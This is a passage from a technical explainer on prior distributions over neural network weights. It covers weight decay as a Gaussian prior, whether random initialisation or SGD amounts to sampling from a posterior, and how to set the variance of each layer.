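# Prior distributions over neural network weights and their relation to random initialisation

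## Background: priors, posteriors and starting weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. The distribution before any data are observed is the prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, which determines the network's predictions and their uncertainty. An ordinary network also begins with a distribution over weights, the initialiser, because a random draw is a good starting point for training. The prior and the initialiser serve different purposes, but they often have nearly the same formula, independent Gaussians centred on zero.

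The Bayesian treatment of neural networks dates from the early 1990s. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) approximated the posterior over weights by a Gaussian, put error bars on a network's weights and outputs, and compared models by a Bayesian score called the evidence. Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996) drew samples from the posterior instead, and worked out what a prior over weights implies as the network grows very large.

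### A small network

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to the sum. In the notation of Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, layer $\ell$ computes

$$g^{(\ell)} = w^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \phi\big(g^{(\ell)}\big),$$

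where $h^{(0)}$ is the input and the matrix $w^{(\ell)}$ holds the layer's weights, biases included. A common choice of $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has six weights into the hidden layer, three into the output and four biases, so 13 parameters in all. If one hidden unit has weights 0.5 and −0.25 and bias 0.1, its weighted sum on the input (1, 2) is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The fan-in of a unit is the number of inputs that feed it, which here is two for each hidden unit and three for the output. From here on, $w$ is the vector of all the parameters, and $f(x, w)$ is the network's output on input $x$.

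### Bayes' rule for weights

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, the probability of the training data $D$ if the weights are $w$. For regression the usual assumption is that each observed $y$ equals $f(x, w)$ plus Gaussian noise with some standard deviation $s$. For classification the network's outputs become class probabilities. The posterior is then

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

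The denominator $p(D)$ is the evidence. It does not depend on $w$, so the posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior.

To predict the output $y^*$ for a new input $x^*$, a Bayesian network averages over every possible weight vector, each one counting in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Replacing $p(w \mid D)$ with $p(w)$ in the same integral gives the prior predictive distribution, which describes the network's outputs before conditioning on any data.

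Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, with $y = wx$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the prior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If four observations at $x = 1$ average 2, the posterior is Gaussian with mean 8/5 = 1.6 and variance 1/5 = 0.2. Least squares would estimate the weight as 2, so the prior moves the estimate towards zero. At $x = 5$, averaging predictions over the posterior gives a mean of 8 and a variance of 25 × 0.2 + 1 = 6. Using only the posterior mean, $w = 1.6$, gives the same predicted mean but a variance of 1, because it ignores the remaining uncertainty about $w$.

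In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal sampled from the posterior over the weights of a small network, with 16 hidden units and 200 noisy training cases, that predicted the position of a robot arm from two inputs. Under conventional training with no penalty on the weights, test error fell and then rose. Averaging the outputs of 250 networks sampled from the posterior gave a squared test error of 0.00559, slightly better than any conventional run, even though the best conventional runs used penalty constants taken from the Bayesian runs. The more useful result is probably that the sampled networks disagreed most on inputs far from the training data, where error bars should be wide.

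### Weight decay is a Gaussian prior

A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ gives a weight $w_i$ a density proportional to $\exp(-w_i^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. Minus the logarithm of that is $w_i^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. If the weights are independent, their densities multiply and the logarithms add, so minus the log of the whole posterior is

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_n \big(y_n - f(x_n, w)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i^2 + \text{constant}.$$

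The weight vector that minimises this is the most probable one, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The right-hand side is squared error plus a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay, which practitioners were already using to stop networks from fitting noise. Multiplying through by $2s^2$ makes the coefficient on the penalty $s^2/\sigma^2$, the noise variance over the prior variance. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a prior of standard deviation 1, the coefficient is 0.01. Halving the prior's standard deviation raises it to 0.04. Training code often averages the squared error over the $N$ examples instead of summing it, which divides the equivalent coefficient by $N$, so converting a decay constant from such code into a prior variance requires multiplying it by $N$ first.

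Other penalties also correspond to priors. As Arbel and colleagues note, a Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, gives a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and a completely flat prior gives no penalty. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, used the correspondence to choose the decay constants by the evidence, without a validation set. On an interpolation problem, the evidence tracked test error closely across networks of different sizes. It tracked test error much less well when MacKay gave every weight the same decay rate, which is equivalent to one shared prior variance.

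MAP estimation uses the prior, but its predictions are not Bayesian because it keeps one weight vector and discards the posterior spread around it. In the single-weight model, it returns 1.6 and ignores the posterior variance of 0.2.

### What an initialiser does

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The initialiser supplies the first weight vector, which must meet two requirements.

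One reason to initialise weights randomly is to break the symmetry between hidden units. If two hidden units start with identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, they produce the same output on every input and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical however long training runs. A layer of 500 such units can do no more than a single unit.

Starting weights also need a suitable scale, because each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by some factor. Over twenty layers, a factor of one half shrinks the variance to about a millionth of its original value, and a factor of two increases it about a millionfold. Gradients can vanish or explode in the same way as they pass back through the layers. To prevent this, the usual initialiser draws each weight from a zero-mean Gaussian or uniform distribution whose variance is inversely proportional to the fan-in, with a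 constant that depends on the activation function $\phi$.

### One distribution in two roles

The prior in the single-weight model, with mean 0 and variance 1, can instead serve as an initialiser for gradient descent. With half the summed squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the least-squares answer by 0.6, so about 0.6% of the original distance remains after ten steps. Starting weights of −1 and 1 both converge to 2, and increasing the initialiser's variance to 100 does not change this limit.

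Changing the prior variance changes the posterior mean, which is 1.995 at variance 100 and 0.57 at variance 0.1. More data reduce the prior's influence but don't remove it. With 100 observations averaging 2, the original prior gives a posterior mean of 1.98. If gradient descent includes the matching weight decay, it ends at 1.6, the posterior mean under the original prior, from any starting point. In this model, the prior therefore enters ordinary training through the decay term rather than the starting weights.

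| | Prior | Initialiser |
|---|---|---|
| Where it enters | the posterior itself | the first step of training |
| Effect of longer training or sampling | none: it stays in the formula | fades, if there is one best answer |
| Effect of more data | its pull weakens | none directly |
| Nearest equivalent in ordinary training | weight decay | the starting weights |

A large network usually has many weight vectors that fit the training data about equally well, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it started. This dependence is why people ask whether an initialiser could count as a prior. Arbel and colleagues describe choosing an initialiser as a non-Bayesian procedure that can also be read as choosing a prior, and they expect progress on either problem to help with the other.

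Some Bayesian methods use both a prior and an initialisation distribution. Neal (2022) notes in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* that a sampler must start from some weight vector, possibly a random one. The sampler discards its early steps so that the starting point does not affect the result, but it uses the prior at every step.

### Tails, covariance and functions

The tails of a distribution are the regions far from its centre. A Gaussian has thin tails, so a draw lands more than five standard deviations from the centre less than once in a million tries. A Cauchy distribution, a common heavy-tailed alternative, puts about one draw in eight more than five scale units from the centre. A network with heavy-tailed weights therefore has a few very large weights among many small ones.

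Covariance measures whether two weights tend to vary together. For zero-mean weights it is the average of their product, which is positive if they tend to share a sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if they are independent.

It is hard to have prior beliefs about individual weights, because a single weight rarely means anything. Neal (1994) argued in *Priors for Infinite Networks* that what matters is the prior over functions that the prior over weights implies. For a network with one hidden layer, this prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider, under any suitably scaled independent prior over weights with finite variance (Fortuin, 2021, *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*). A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a function called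 the kernel. The convergence follows from the central limit theorem, because the network's output is a sum of many small independent contributions, one from each hidden unit.

### Approximating the posterior

The integrals in Bayes' rule have no closed form for a neural network, and with millions of weights no one can compute them on a grid. Four approximations are common in the literature.

- **Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)** simulates a random walk through weight space whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients on the full data to take long, well-aimed steps. Stochastic-gradient MCMC (SG-MCMC) uses small batches, which is cheaper and less exact.
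- **Mean-field variational inference** fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, adjusting the means and variances until the product is as close as possible to the posterior. It cannot represent covariance between weights, and it tends to understate uncertainty.
- **The Laplace approximation** finds the MAP estimate and places a Gaussian there, with a covariance that matches the curvature of the log posterior at that point. MacKay's early work used it.
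- **Ensembles** train several networks from different starting weights and average their predictions. Nothing in the recipe targets a posterior, though Arbel and colleagues report that Bayesian methods often struggle to beat it.

In the 2022 talk, Neal doubts that either a Gaussian around one peak or a simple variational family captures the true posterior well. He prefers MCMC, which becomes exact in the limit of long runs. But MCMC is slow. For a network of 239,370 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, 500 HMC iterations took 11 days on one graphics processor. Most experiments on priors therefore use a faster approximation, and their results may reflect the approximation as much as the prior.

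### Temperature

Many Bayesian networks in practice do not use the posterior as Bayes' rule gives it. They raise its density to a power,

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. $T = 1$ is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 the posterior is cold, more concentrated around its peaks, and above 1 it is warm and more spread out. In the single-weight model, $T = 0.1$ leaves the mean at 1.6 and cuts the variance from 0.2 to 0.02. As $T$ goes to zero the whole distribution collapses onto the MAP estimate, which is what training with weight decay looks for.

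A variant applies the power to the likelihood alone, as *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes. With $T = 0.1$, the four observations then count as forty, the posterior mean moves to 1.95, and the prior loses most of its influence.

The cold posterior effect is the tendency of Bayesian neural networks to predict better at some temperature $T$ below 1 than at $T = 1$. It first drew attention in image and text classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) also found a clear correlation between lower temperature and better performance in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, on a set of small Atari-style games. The effect is puzzling because $T = 1$ is the correct update when the prior and likelihood are right and inference is exact. Researchers still dispute which of these three conditions fails.

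## Deciding whether the initial weights act as a prior

Deep-learning libraries provide initialisers, and few people have strong opinions about priors over weights, so the initialiser's distribution is often used as the prior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) describes this as the most common choice.

Using the initialisation distribution as a prior is harmless if someone then computes the posterior, because Bayes' rule works with any prior. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin distinguish the two in a footnote. Training without a penalty has an initialisation distribution but no prior, MAP estimation has both, and full Bayesian inference needs only the prior. By their own account, they chose a Gaussian prior and borrowed the initialiser's conventions for its variances.

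A much stronger claim is that ordinary training from a random start performs the Bayesian update, with the initialisation distribution as the prior. Networks trained from different starting weights would then be samples from the posterior, and an ordinary ensemble of them would be a Bayesian neural network. The claim holds exactly for one simple model.

### Linear regression without noise

Consider a model with two weights and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2, with no noise. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly.

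Suppose the draw from the prior is (0.5, −0.5), which gives an output of 0. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 1), so gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights. It stops at (1.5, 0.5), where the weights sum to 2 and still differ by 1.

The sum and difference of two independent Gaussians with equal variances are independent, so learning the sum doesn't change the distribution of the difference. Under the exact posterior, the sum is 2 and the difference still has mean 0 and variance 2, as under the prior. Gradient descent also sets the sum to 2 and leaves the difference at its initial value. Over many random initialisations, the final weights average (1, 1) and each has variance 0.5, which matches the posterior.

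With more weights and more examples, let $X$ be the matrix of inputs, one row per example, and $y$ the vector of targets. As long as no example is a linear combination of the others, gradient descent from $w_0$ ends at

$$w_\infty = w_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}(y - Xw_0).$$

If $w_0$ comes from an isotropic Gaussian prior, $w_\infty$ is an exact posterior sample. Matthews, Hron and colleagues called this "sample-then-optimize" in a paper at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

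The result depends on the prior variances being equal. If the two weights have prior variances 4 and 1, the posterior has mean (1.6, 0.4) and variance 0.8 for each weight. Gradient descent started from draws of that prior instead gives a mean of (1, 1) and variances of 1.25, because it moves both weights equally despite their different prior variances. Making each weight's step size proportional to its prior variance restores the exact result. This matters in practice because initialisers usually give different layers different variances, while plain gradient descent uses one step size throughout.

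### Weight decay and noisy targets

If we add weight decay towards zero to the two-weight model, with penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and half the squared error as the loss, every start leads to (0.995, 0.995), the MAP estimate. The initial draw from the prior then no longer affects the final weights.

However, the weights forget their starting point slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the error on the training example shrinks by about a fifth at each step, so the model fits the data within a few dozen steps. The difference between the weights shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so about half of it remains after 700 steps and almost none after 10,000. Runs that stop early therefore keep much of the prior's spread, while long runs keep almost none, although both fit the data.

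Noise in the targets requires another change. To draw an exact posterior sample for a linear model with noise variance $s^2$ and prior variance $\sigma^2$, draw $w_0$ from the prior, add fresh noise $\varepsilon_n$ of variance $s^2$ to each target, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_n \big(y_n + \varepsilon_n - x_n^\top w\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2.$$

The penalty pulls the weights towards the prior draw instead of towards zero. In the single-weight model from the previous section, with four observations averaging 2, the minimum is at $(8 + \sum_n \varepsilon_n + w_0)/5$. Its mean is 1.6 and its variance is (4 + 1)/25 = 0.2, the same as the posterior. Leaving out either ingredient makes the variance too small:

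| Recipe in the single-weight model | Mean | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, original targets | 2 | 0 |
| Weight decay towards zero, original targets | 1.6 | 0 |
| Penalty towards a prior draw, original targets | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Weight decay towards zero, noisy targets | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Penalty towards a prior draw, noisy targets | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Exact posterior | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Anchored ensembles use the recipe in the third row. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce et al., 2018) describes an algorithm in which each ensemble member draws an "anchor" from the prior, and a penalty pulls its weights towards that anchor. The algorithm leaves the targets unchanged. The starting weights come from a separate draw, so the prior enters through the anchor rather than the initialisation.

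An anchored ensemble underestimates a weight's variance by a larger factor when the data determine that weight more strongly. If the prior variance is 1 and the data supply $c$ times as much information as the prior, the ensemble's variance is $1/(1+c)^2$, while the correct variance is $1/(1+c)$. For $c = 4$, as in the table, the ensemble's variance is five times too small. For $c = 0.1$, it is 0.83 and the correct variance is 0.91. Large networks have many combinations of weights that the data barely constrain, so the approximation is probably better for them than the table suggests. *SAE* (2022), which trains the members one after another, treats the anchored optima as only approximate posterior samples.

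For linear models, an exact alternative leaves the targets unchanged. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (Antorán et al., 2022) moves the random noise from the data term into the penalty, which makes gradients from small batches of data less variable. In the single-weight model, this means drawing the anchor with variance 5 instead of 1, which gives the correct variance of 5/25 = 0.2.

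None of this is exact when the output is a non-linear function of the weights, as in a neural network. *Randomize-Then-Optimize* (2014) derives the distribution that the perturbed optimisation samples from in the non-linear case, then corrects the samples by accepting or rejecting each one or by reweighting them. It demonstrates the method on small and medium-sized problems.

### Wide networks

A very wide network comes close to being linear while it trains. Each weight moves so little that a first-order expansion around the starting weights $w_0$ describes the whole of training:

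$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, w_0) + \nabla_w f(x, w_0)^\top (w - w_0).$$

This would seem to bring back the exact result for linear regression, but it does not. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain why and propose a repair. The argument uses two kernels. One is $K$, the kernel of the Gaussian process that a wide network's initial outputs follow. The other is the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, where $\Theta(x, x')$ is the inner product of the gradients of the output at $x$ and at $x'$. It measures how far a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. If $f_0$ is the initial function, training on squared error to convergence gives

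$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\big(f_0(X) - y\big).$$

This has the same form as the formula for linear regression, and $f_\infty$ would be a posterior sample if $f_0$ were a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$. But $f_0$ has kernel $K$, which is only the last layer's contribution to $\Theta$. Every earlier layer also contributes to $\Theta$, so $f_0$ has too little variance for $f_\infty$ to be a posterior sample.

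The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, with the weights scaled so that the initial output has variance 1 at each input, $K$ between them is 0.61, while $\Theta$ is 0.94 between them and 2 for each input with itself. Suppose the network trains on the first input, with target 1 and no noise, and predicts at the second.

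| Method | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, prior kernel $K$ | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Plain ensemble, all layers trained | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Exact posterior, prior kernel $\Theta$ | 0.47 | 1.56 |

The plain ensemble has the same mean as the posterior under $\Theta$ but less than half its variance, and it matches neither posterior. He and colleagues prove that the variance of an ensemble of wide networks never exceeds that of the posterior under $\Theta$.

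One way to recover a posterior is to train only the last layer. The trained networks are then samples from the posterior under $K$, by the same argument as in linear regression, but the earlier layers keep their random weights and learn nothing. He and colleagues instead add a random function to the output of each network and train all the layers:

1. Draw starting weights $w_0$ from the initialiser as usual.
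2. Draw a second, independent set of weights and set its last layer to zero. Call the result $w^*$.
3. Define $\delta(x) = \nabla_w f(x, w_0)^\top w^*$, and train $f(x, w) + \delta(x)$ on the data, keeping $\delta$ fixed.

In the wide limit, $\delta$ is independent of $f_0$ and has kernel $\Theta - K$, so $f_0 + \delta$ has kernel $\Theta$. Since $\delta$ is fixed, it does not alter the gradients. Each trained network is then an exact posterior sample under the prior with kernel $\Theta$. Noisy data require random noise on the targets and a penalty on distance from the initial weights, as already described for linear models. The initialiser is still not the prior in this recipe, because the random functions it produces have kernel $K$.

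On a one-dimensional regression with 20 training points and two hidden layers of 512 units, the modified ensemble reproduced the variance of the exact posterior under $\Theta$, and the other methods were overconfident away from the data. He et al. also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters. The modified ensembles made about 0.2% more errors on digits alone. On the mixture, among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6, their error was more than 15% lower than the alternatives' because their predictions on letters were less confident. When the training images were colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and the unfamiliar test images were house numbers, there was no clear difference between the methods. The theory covers only networks whose weights barely move during training, and it may not apply to the last experiment.

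### Gradient descent with added noise

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added to every weight at every step. It does sample from a posterior, but the prior comes from the training settings and not from the starting weights. Suppose the training objective is the average squared error over $P$ examples plus weight decay with constant $\gamma$:

$$U(w) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_n \big(f(x_n, w) - y_n\big)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

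With step size $\eta$, noise temperature $\tau$ and a fresh standard Gaussian vector $\xi$ at each step, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla U(w) + \sqrt{2\eta\tau}\,\xi.$$

For small steps, the probability density $p$ of the weights changes according to the Fokker–Planck equation,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\big(p\,\nabla U + \tau\nabla p\big).$$

The term $p\nabla U$ describes the movement of probability downhill, and $\tau\nabla p$ describes how the noise spreads it out. The density stops changing when the two cancel, so that $\nabla \log p = -\nabla U/\tau$. Integrating gives $p(w) \propto e^{-U(w)/\tau}$, or

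$$-\log p(w) = \frac{1}{P\tau}\sum_n \big(f(x_n, w) - y_n\big)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2\tau}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

This is the log posterior from the previous section with prior variance $\sigma^2 = \tau/\gamma$ and noise variance $s^2 = P\tau/2$. Doubling the weight decay therefore halves the prior variance, while doubling the temperature doubles both variances. If $U$ is minus the log of the full posterior instead of an average loss, $\tau$ is the temperature $T$ of the previous section. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalence with the log posterior to study trained networks as draws from a posterior.

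The variance of the starting weights, $\sigma_0^2$, does not appear in the final distribution, but it can persist for a long time. In a direction in weight space that the data do not constrain, the variance after time $t$ (the number of steps times $\eta$) is

$$\sigma_0^2\,e^{-2\gamma t} + \frac{\tau}{\gamma}\big(1 - e^{-2\gamma t}\big).$$

With 1,000 examples, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, both $\tau$ and $\gamma$ must be 0.00002. At a step size of 0.01, the contribution of the starting variance then takes about 1.7 million steps to halve. Drawing a sampler's initial weights from the prior is useful because it avoids this wait. $\sigma_0^2$ then already equals $\tau/\gamma$, so the variance in such directions stays constant.

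Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, is also noisy because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, point out that SGD with a constant step size first approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. It settles into a distribution there that can approximate the posterior with suitable settings. But Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, find an exact match to Langevin dynamics only if the gradient noise is constant and equally strong in every direction.

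Real gradient noise tends to be stronger in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another, so the posterior variance is four times as large in the first direction. If the gradient noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the extra noise in the second direction cancels the extra pull towards the minimum, and SGD ends with the same variance in both directions.

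### Does ordinary training sample from the posterior?

Although the theory for SGD breaks down in detail, SGD's results might still resemble posterior samples. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on several standard networks and datasets. They trained networks repeatedly to zero training error and estimated the probability that SGD would end at each function. For the same functions, they estimated the Bayesian posterior probability given zero training error. The prior was the distribution over functions that random initial weights produce.

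Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of SGD reaching a function correlated well with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. A tiny fraction of functions with high posterior probability also accounted for most of what SGD found. They concluded that SGD is Bayesian to first order, and that the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the network's architecture. This is good evidence that the initialiser's prior over functions is related to what training finds, but weaker evidence for the uncertainty estimates of an ensemble. The Bayesian probabilities came from Gaussian-process approximations, and when functions have very different probabilities, estimates can correlate well overall and still be far off for any one function.

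The related volume hypothesis is that training finds networks that generalise well because they occupy more of weight space than networks that fit the data but generalise badly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to measure this space. They take the region of weight space around a trained network where its behaviour stays nearly the same. They measure the change in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities, and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The network's local volume is the probability that a draw from the initialiser lands in this region.

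To estimate the initialiser's probability of landing in the region where the divergence stays within the cutoff, the method picks a random direction and uses binary search to find how far the weights can move that way before leaving the region. It then integrates the initialiser's density along the ray and averages over many directions. For a uniform density and $n$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^n$, where $r(u)$ is the distance to the boundary in direction $u$. Since $n$ may be in the millions, the few longest rays determine the average, and a sample of directions almost always misses them.

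Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 0.1. Nearly every random direction reaches the boundary at about 0.14, but a sphere of the same volume has a radius of 0.32. A volume estimate based on these directions is therefore about 350 orders of magnitude too small. To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample the flatter directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already stores. Their estimate is still effectively a lower bound, because the chance of overestimating by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$.

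Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model, at 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or nearly 12 factors of ten for each of its 31 million weights. Such a small probability is little evidence about whether training is Bayesian, since a posterior can concentrate on regions that are extremely unlikely under the prior. The relevant comparison is between networks that fit the same training data.

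Scherlis and Belrose compared the local volumes of two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to its loss that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images, so that it fitted the training data but generalised poorly. The poisoned network had the larger local volume until about step 30,000, when it began to overfit. By the end of training, it had the smaller one, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

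They nonetheless think that the strong version of the hypothesis, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. Langevin dynamics would sample from it only after unrealistically long runs, and SGD has the further problem that its distribution is wrong at small scales. In their toy model, the loss is quadratic and the starting weights have variance 1 in every direction. After time $t$ of gradient descent without noise, the variance in a direction of curvature $h$ is $e^{-2ht}$. For curvatures of 1 and 4 at $t = 1$, the variances are 0.14 and 0.0003, a ratio of about 400, whereas the posterior ratio would be 4.

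They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood containing it, whatever happens within that neighbourhood. For two low-loss regions $A$ and $B$, with $\mu_0$ the initialiser's distribution,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{end in } A)}{P(\text{end in } B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\text{mean density in } A}{\text{mean density in } B},$$

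where the densities are those of the trained weights relative to the initialiser. If training sampled from the posterior, the second term would be zero for regions with equal training loss. A restricted form of the hypothesis requires only that the first term be larger than the second. The poisoning experiment supports this indirectly, because it measured the first term and not the second. A direct test would have to estimate the probability of all the starting weights that lead to a given behaviour, and Scherlis and Belrose suggest this as future work.

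### Bias from the start without a prior

Starting weights can affect the solution even when there is no randomness to interpret as a prior. Researchers call this effect implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay et al., 2021) distinguishes the scale of the starting weights (their overall size) from their shape (the relative sizes of different weights and layers).

The effect of shape appears in a network with a single linear hidden unit, whose output is $a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$. This is a linear function with effective weights $\beta = (aw_1, aw_2)$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $a^2$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ change at the same rate, so $a^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$ keeps its initial value throughout training. Take the earlier example, with input (1, 1) and target 2, and two different starts:

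- With $a = 10$ and $w = (0.1, 0)$, training moves $w$ and hardly changes $a$. It ends near $\beta = (1.5, 0.5)$.
- With $a = 0.1$ and $w = (10, 0)$, training moves $a$ and hardly changes $w$. It ends near $\beta = (2, 0)$.

Both initialisations compute the same function, $\beta = (1, 0)$, and have the same total squared weight, but training from one finds the solution nearest to the starting function, while training from the other rescales that function. Azulay and colleagues derived an explicit expression for the quantity that training minimises among all solutions that fit the data in networks of this kind. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives a different expression and extends the analysis to the harder case in which $w$ starts larger than $a$. In that case $a$ can change sign during training, and the paper proves that it does so at most once.

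In a network with effective weights $\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, if all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value $\alpha$, the initial function is zero whatever $\alpha$ is, but $\alpha$ still affects which solution training finds. For one example with input (1, 2) and target 2, starting at $\alpha = 10$ leads to $\beta = (0.4, 0.8)$, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Starting at $\alpha = 0.01$ leads to about (0.01, 0.995), which nearly ignores the first input. The initial scale therefore changes the penalty that training implicitly applies. This effect has no Bayesian reading, because every run at a given $\alpha$ gives the same answer.

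### A test for a training recipe

The following questions settle most cases.

1. Does the code sample from a posterior, for example by Langevin dynamics or HMC? If so, the prior is the one in the objective, and the starting weights affect only how long the sampler must run.
2. Is there weight decay, and has it had time to act? Multiply the step size by the decay constant and the number of steps. If the product is $k$, a fraction of about $e^{-k}$ of each starting weight remains in directions that the data leave alone. A run with step size 0.1, decay 0.0005 and 78,000 steps has $k = 3.9$ and keeps 2%, so any prior is in the decay term, and its variance is rarely that of the initialiser. A run with step size 0.0001, decay 0.01 and 100,000 steps has $k = 0.1$ and keeps about 90%.
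3. If the start survives, is the output linear in the weights being trained? A linear model or a network with only its last layer trained gives exact posterior samples, provided that the targets have no noise and the step sizes match the prior variances. Noisy targets need the perturbation and the penalty towards the prior draw. A wide network with all its layers trained also needs the added random function.
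4. For anything else, double the starting weights of the last layer and retrain with several random seeds. In a wide network with noise-free targets, an initialiser that acts as a prior leaves the average prediction unchanged and doubles the spread away from the data. If neither changes, the start is only a start. If the average moves, the starting weights are biasing the solution in some other way. In the ReLU example above, training all the layers would move the average prediction from 0.47 to 0.39.

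The same questions apply to pretrained weights, which can be either a starting point or the centre of a prior.

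## Setting the variance of each layer

An independent Gaussian prior centred on zero leaves only the variances to choose, and most people choose one per layer. The calculation used to derive the standard initialisers also gives the size of a network's outputs under the prior, so it helps with this choice.

### The signal going forwards

Take a unit with $n$ inputs $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and no bias. Its weights are independent with mean 0 and variance $v$, and its weighted sum is $g = \sum_j w_j h_j$. The cross terms in $g^2$ average to zero over random weights, because the product of two different weights has mean zero. What remains is

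$$E[g^2] = n\,v\,E[h^2].$$

If the previous layer consists of ReLU units, each input $h$ is a weighted sum from that layer with negative values replaced by zero. Positive and negative sums are equally likely, so the ReLU removes half of the mean square. From one layer to the next,

$$E[g_\ell^2] = \frac{n\,v}{2}\,E[g_{\ell-1}^2].$$

A layer with a fan-in of 100 therefore halves the variance of the signal if its weight variance is 0.01 and preserves it if its weight variance is 0.02. The formula is exact at any width.

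*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) sets the factor to 1, which gives $v = 2/n$. (This is Kaiming He, not the He of the modified ensembles in the previous section.) The first layer needs only $1/n$, because no ReLU acts on the raw inputs, but the paper uses $2/n$ there too, since an extra factor of two in one layer does not compound with depth. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope $a$ instead of zeroing them, needs $2/\big((1+a^2)n\big)$. Tanh units are nearly linear for small inputs, so the factor of one half disappears and the usual rule is $1/n$.

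### Gradients and Glorot's compromise

Gradients pass backward through the same weights, so the gradient at a unit is a weighted sum over the units it feeds. The number of those units, the fan-out $m$, replaces the fan-in $n$. The ReLU again contributes a factor of 1/2, because its slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Keeping the gradient's variance constant therefore requires $v = 2/m$, which differs from $2/n$ unless the two widths are equal.

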